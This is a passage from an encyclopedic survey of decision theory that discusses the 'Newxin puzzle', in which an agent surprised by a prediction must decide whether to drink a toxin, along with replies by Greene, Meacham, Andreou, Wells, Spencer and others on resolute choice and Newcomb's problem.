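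This is probably the best defence of a moderate revision, but it raises the question of why the practice should be so narrow. Under a wider practice, people would follow any plan that it would have been best to make, and in the Newxin puzzle they would receive almost $800,000 more on average. The narrow practice has practical advantages. People usually know what they resolved to do, but they could easily be wrong about what they should have resolved. Surprise predictions may also be rare. In Greene's everyday examples, such as decisions about tenure and parole, the candidates generally know that somebody will be judging them. These are good reasons for forgetful people with limited time to keep to the narrow practice, but they do not apply to the agent holding the vial, who knows the odds and can easily work out which plan would have been best.

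She might instead have protected herself years ago by resolving that, whenever a prediction surprised her, she would act as she would have resolved to act had she known about it. Gauthier's general policies suggest this approach. Because she would actually have made the resolution, she could drink on Monday without leaving McClennen's theory. But the resolution doesn't help people who never thought of making it, and it comes too late for some predictions. Suppose the stranger makes his prediction in January, she adopts her general resolution in March, and he offers her the vial in April. By March the million is either in her account or not. The best policy she can adopt then is to drink if the prediction is made after March and refuse if it was made before. People who would drink anyway did better in January, without making any resolution.

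A revisionist could give up the appeal to success and defend resolutions on other grounds. He might say that someone who abandons a resolution when nothing unexpected has happened is failing to govern herself, which would give him a principled reason to treat the two agents differently. But he could no longer object to the standard picture merely because its followers end up poorer, since the surprised agent also ends up poorer under his own theory.

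McClennen seems to have noticed that his theory might need to go further. Greene quotes a footnote from the 1990 book where McClennen leaves open the possibility that an agent who made no resolution should still consider "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point". Greene observes that McClennen does not develop the idea.

McClennen does not concede the whole argument in the footnote. He says only that the imagined resolution might be relevant, not that it is relevant or that it settles what to do. He also does not say when the agent should imagine having made it. If she imagines thinking the matter over on Thursday, before the prediction, she would have resolved to drink, but if she imagines doing so on Saturday, she would have resolved to refuse, because the money was already in place. A theory built on the footnote would have to choose the earlier time and explain why.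 It would also make actual resolutions matter little, since the agent should drink whether or not she made one.

A revisionist could also dismiss the puzzle as incoherent. Andreou cites "Newcomb's Hidden Regress" (2003), in which Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson argue that Newcomb's problem generates a regress that makes it insoluble. But if this defence undermined the Newxin puzzle, it would probably also undermine the forewarned cases that the revisionist uses against the standard picture, because they differ from the puzzle only in when the agent learns of the arrangement.

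### Accepting the radical view or rejecting revisionism

Andreou's conclusion is about where the revisionist approach leads, and both sides can use it. A revisionist can accept that the surprised agent should drink, while a defender of the standard picture can say that drinking is plainly irrational, because the agent has the money, has promised nothing to anyone, and would make herself ill for a day to no purpose. The defender can then conclude that an approach which recommends drinking must contain a mistake.

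Greene takes the first course. He agrees that theories based on actual commitments fail when there is no warning, and he concludes that a successful theory must be based on hypothetical commitments.

For the second course to work, drinking has to seem worse in the Newxin puzzle than it does when the agent made a resolution. Many people may feel that it does, since a person who keeps a resolution is being true to her own decision. But drinking has the same effect on her ends in both cases, because the million is already in the bank and the toxin brings her only a day of pain. Someone who already thinks the forewarned agent would be mad to drink learns nothing new from the case of the surprised agent. The puzzle challenges people who accept the earlier recommendation but balk at this one, since success alone gives them no reason to treat the two differently.

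According to Spencer, in *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, Andreou returned to the puzzle in a 2018 chapter and asked whether a rational person may ever choose an option she knows for certain is the worst available. The agent with the vial has just two options, to stay well or to be ill, and she keeps the million either way.

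## Later theories and replies, 2010 to the present

Few later works discuss the Newxin puzzle by name. Greene cites it briefly in 2013 and again in 2018, and Andreou's 2018 chapter appeared in *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection edited by Arif Ahmed. But several philosophers have discussed the position her argument leads to, that an agent should follow a plan they never made, and the appeal to success that supports it.

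### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010) develops a theory of this kind in *Binding and Its Consequences*, without citing Andreou's paper. He is responding to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who defended the standard picture on the grounds that its followers do badly only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham grants that this would be a fair defense if every theory had the same trouble with such agents, but he constructs one that does not.

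His theory ranks "comprehensive strategies". A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her beliefs at the time, her values and her options. It amounts to a complete set of instructions for a life. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu(w) is how much she initially values the outcome w. To evaluate a strategy CS, she multiplies the initial value of each possible outcome by the probability she would initially have given it on the supposition that she follows CS, then adds up the results. The colon allows the supposition to be either evidential or causal. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

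The formula has no term for what the agent has resolved or promised. Meacham points out that his theory differs from those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen in that its agents need no willpower, plans or foresight. These agents do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to, so it makes no difference that the stranger with the vial takes the agent by surprise. On the evidential reading, she should drink because she would initially have thought the million far more likely given that she drinks in such situations.

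An agent who judges strategies by her initial beliefs can still respond to what she learns later, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief, such as taking an umbrella when she believes it is raining. What she has learned affects what she should do, but not which strategy is best.

Some people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by her current beliefs, the question assumes the standard picture. He would rather judge the theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct, and he admits that some of it is counterintuitive. One example is its advice, on the evidential reading, to leave the $1,000 in the open Newcomb problem. Another is its advice to an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar. Her best strategy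 is to go there and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she believes that she will probably start drinking. Meacham claims only that the theory's existence undermines the excuse about binding, not that the theory is true.

### A prediction with a date

Much depends on which beliefs count as an agent's "initial" beliefs. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent actually had, and prefers the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence.

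Greene objects that such an agent would not know what day it is. Suppose that the stranger in Parfit's desert made his prediction on July 1, 2013. Before that date, a plan to pay would improve the driver's chance of rescue. After it, the plan would only cost her $1,000. Without any evidence, she cannot tell which side of the date she is on, so the best strategy depends on the probability q that she is still on the early side. If the stranger is almost never wrong, a plan to pay is best only when

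q × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

or when q is greater than 0.001. For the vial and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.00125, because drinking then raises the chance of the million by 80 percentage points rather than 100.

These thresholds are low, but Greene can raise them by making the payment larger. If the stranger wanted more than $500,000, even a probability of one half would be too low. Greene can also reduce q by moving the prediction close to the earliest date at which the driver could have existed. Whether she should pay would then depend on when the prediction was made, which seems irrelevant.

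The objection works only against the causal reading. On the evidential reading, a strategy of paying is evidence of a favorable prediction, whether that prediction is past or future. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene argues separately against the evidential reading on the grounds that it implies that people should not smoke in the brain lesion case.

### Inceptive maximization

Greene's 2013 remedy, which he calls inceptive maximization, has the agent ask which plan would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning and then do now what that plan requires. She evaluates the plans using her present values and what she now knows about her situation. If she learns on Monday that the stranger was only guessing, she can see that a plan to drink would never have earned her anything, so she hands back the vial.

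Greene leans towards taking "the beginning" to mean the beginning of everything rather than the beginning of her life. If it meant the beginning of her life, it would matter a great deal whether a prediction came a few moments before or after her birth, which he thinks is arbitrary.

Going back that far looks extravagant, and it is natural to ask why any time before the prediction would not do. Greene answers with a second psychologist. The first, as in Joyce's story, pays $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent will refuse $1,000. The second made her own prediction earlier still, and she pays $1,000,000,000 if she expects the agent to accept. Each is right 90% of the time. Between the two predictions, the best plan is to refuse. Before both, the average results are:

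- accepting: 0.9 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $900,101,000
- refusing: 0.1 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,000

A rule that let her reason from any earlier time would require her both to accept and to refuse. To benefit from every prediction about her choice, she has to reason from a time before any of them was made.

Greene's view has a consequence that is harder to accept than drinking with the million in the bank. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the 2018 collection, Gallow describes him as defending the costly choice even when the agent can see that she has not been given the million. The predictor is sometimes wrong about drinkers, so some of them will check their phones and find nothing. An agent could instead plan to drink only if she finds the money. A predictor who forecasts simply whether she will drink is right about her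 whether he pays her or not, and Meacham stipulates that a predictor in this position is stingy and leaves nothing. Given that stipulation, the selective plan usually earns nothing and the best plan is to drink regardless, even though an unlucky drinker ends up ill and no richer. People who can just about accept Greene's advice to the agent who found the million may well reject it in this case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give similar advice for a different reason in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, and a good predictor's forecast depends on what that output will be. According to the Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's problem*, theories of this family hold that an agent should decide as though she were choosing the logical output of her own decision algorithm. If the agent's procedure leads her to drink, the predictor will probably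 have foreseen it. She therefore drinks even when she can see her bank balance, just as she would leave the $1,000 in the open Newcomb problem, and a warning would change nothing. Greene quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such agents "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act". He thinks their theory might avoid his problem about dates, since it does not rely on causation or time.

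### Testing theories instead of acts

In 2018, Greene asks why success should count for so much, using drug trials as his model. A pharmacist varies the treatment, holds constant whatever does not depend on it, and records how the patients do. Decision theorists can run the same kind of experiment in thought, but they first have to decide what to vary.

An experiment that varies the agent's *act* should hold the stranger's prediction constant, because nothing she does on Monday affects what he did on Friday. Refusing the toxin then does better by the equivalent of $1,000. An experiment that varies her *decision theory* should let the prediction vary too, because the way she makes decisions was already in place on Friday and the prediction depended on it. Theories that recommend drinking then do better by almost $800,000. Greene regards both as proper experiments. In his view, causal theorists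 and their critics disagree about Newcomb's problem because they vary different things.

He prefers to vary theories because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a hindrance. Allowing for differences in ability, belief and luck, the most rational people should tend to do best. He takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Game theorists could find no reason to favor either answer, which suggests choosing at random and winning half the time. Most people say heads and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is a rational one "whatever its rationalization".

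Greene adds conditions to keep the test fair. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and nobody may reward or punish them for the theory they hold. The last condition excludes cases such as a demon who kills causal decision theorists, which would be no evidence against causal decision theory. The stranger with the vial meets the condition because he cares only about whether people drink.

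The test also sets a limit that Greene's earlier view lacked. The experiment starts when the agent is first able to adopt a decision theory. If the stranger made his forecast before she was born, her theory cannot have influenced it, and Greene says that we would then be testing whatever produced her. In 2013 he had thought it arbitrary to draw a line at birth. The change makes his view less extreme, but it lets his opponents reply that the agent holding the vial is equally unable to change the theory she had last Friday.

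### Equal opportunities

Causal theorists have an answer to this comparison. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes Bluecomb, a case in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The people who take one box will be much richer, but only because of their eye color, and each of them has given up $1,000. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no different. The predictor might use a brain scan and reward some neural property that people who take one box tend to have, which gives them a chance at $1,000,000 that the others lack.

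Wells still treats success as relevant in some cases. In another of his examples, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. Since everyone had the same opportunities, the difference in wealth shows who chose well.

If we compare people with equal opportunities in the Newxin puzzle, refusers are better off by the equivalent of $1,000, both among those who found the million and among those who found nothing. Wells also considers an open case, in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee not to look. An evidential theorist would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she expects to earn $900,000 if she chooses without looking and $101,000 if she looks. People who look and still leave the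 $1,000 do best on average. Wells calls their behavior insane and attributes their wealth to the opportunities they were given.

Greene and Wells disagree about the comparison with eye color. A person's eye color does not depend on how she makes decisions, but the stranger's forecast does. Greene counts opportunities among the benefits of following a good decision theory, so for him equalizing them is like testing a vaccine only on people who have already caught the disease. Wells holds that an agent's circumstances when she chooses are outside her control and should play no part in judging her choice. More figures about average wealth will not resolve this, because they disagree about whom to compare.

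Ahmed offers evidential theorists a different reply, which Spencer describes in his review of the 2018 collection. Ahmed counts something as an opportunity for an agent if her confidence in it depends on what she currently intends to do. By this definition, everyone in the closed Newcomb problem has the same opportunities, and people who take one box are again richer. Spencer objects that on this definition we could improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them about their prospects. The reply also does not help someone who wants to defend drinking. Once the agent has seen her balance, she is certain about the million whatever she intends, so even by Ahmed's definition, people who found the million and people who didn't find it have unequal opportunities.

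Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, start from a principle that rules out drinking more directly. The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Spencer and Wells hold that an agent who knows the actual values of all her options may choose only one with the highest actual value. They regard such choices as the easy part of decision theory and choices under uncertainty as the interesting part. Their case for taking both boxes does not depend on the principle that a rational agent never takes a causally dominated option, which they reject. The agent with the vial knows exactly what each option would bring her, so by the actual-value principle she should refuse. A revisionist has to deny that principle, but he already did so when he told the *forewarned* agent to drink.

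### Preparation and restraint

Burgess, who also connects Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, defends the problem against Maitzen and Wilson's charge that it makes no sense. According to Wikipedia's article on the problem, he says a person should commit herself to taking one box before the predictor has collected information about her, because she can still influence the forecast. After that she should take both boxes, and if she hasn't committed by then, she has only herself to blame for being poor. This advice fits the standard picture well, but it is little use in the Newxin puzzle, where the first stage is over before the agent has heard of the predictor, and it seems unfair to blame her for not preparing.

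In her 2018 chapter, "Newcomb's Problem, Rationality, and Restraint", Andreou brings in a puzzle without a predictor, from Warren Quinn's "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A person wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Each week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can barely feel the difference between one setting and the next, if at all, so every increase seems worth the money. After enough increases, she is in so much pain that she would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

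She would do well to stop at some moderate setting. Once there, though, she finds one more step as attractive as all the earlier ones, so to stop she must choose the option she likes less. In this she resembles the agent holding the vial. Spencer takes Andreou to ask whether such a choice is ever permissible, while Gallow asks the stronger question of whether rationality could *require* her to bring about an outcome she likes less than another she could have had.

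The self-torturer case also raises a version of the Newxin question. A resolute chooser who planned at the start to stop at the fifteenth setting would stop there, but McClennen's theory gives her no reason to stop if she drifted there without a plan. She is still better off than the surprised agent with the vial, who has nothing left to gain, because most of the pain lies ahead of her and she can benefit from making a plan now.

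Quinn's case seems to conflict with Greene's claim that, apart from cases involving infinities, only reliable prediction makes followers of the standard picture do worse than others. Greene could reply that standard decision theory rules out the self-torturer's preferences because they are circular. The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, yet prefers the first to the last.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou (2022) returns to the broader subject of sticking to plans. Andreou observes that committing to an option can look redundant if a person would have preferred it anyway, and irrational if not. Yet people sometimes need to commit to an option they like less in order to cooperate or control themselves. If it can be rational to be resolute, paying for a device that forces them to follow through may be a needlessly roundabout way to get these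 benefits.

Gauthier's defence of drinking the toxin relied on a contrast between judging an act and judging the way of deliberating that led to it. Andreou also suggests that this contrast may be too simple. We can judge either one as a whole or as it unfolds through time, and she thinks the verdicts will agree as long as we judge both in the same way. On this view, Levy would have switched standards by calling the course of intending and drinking rational but the drinking itself irrational.

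Andreou uses "resoluteness" to mean a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one now prefers. The surprised agent has no plan, so any reason she has to drink must come from the merits of a way of deliberating that would have led her to drink with or without a plan.
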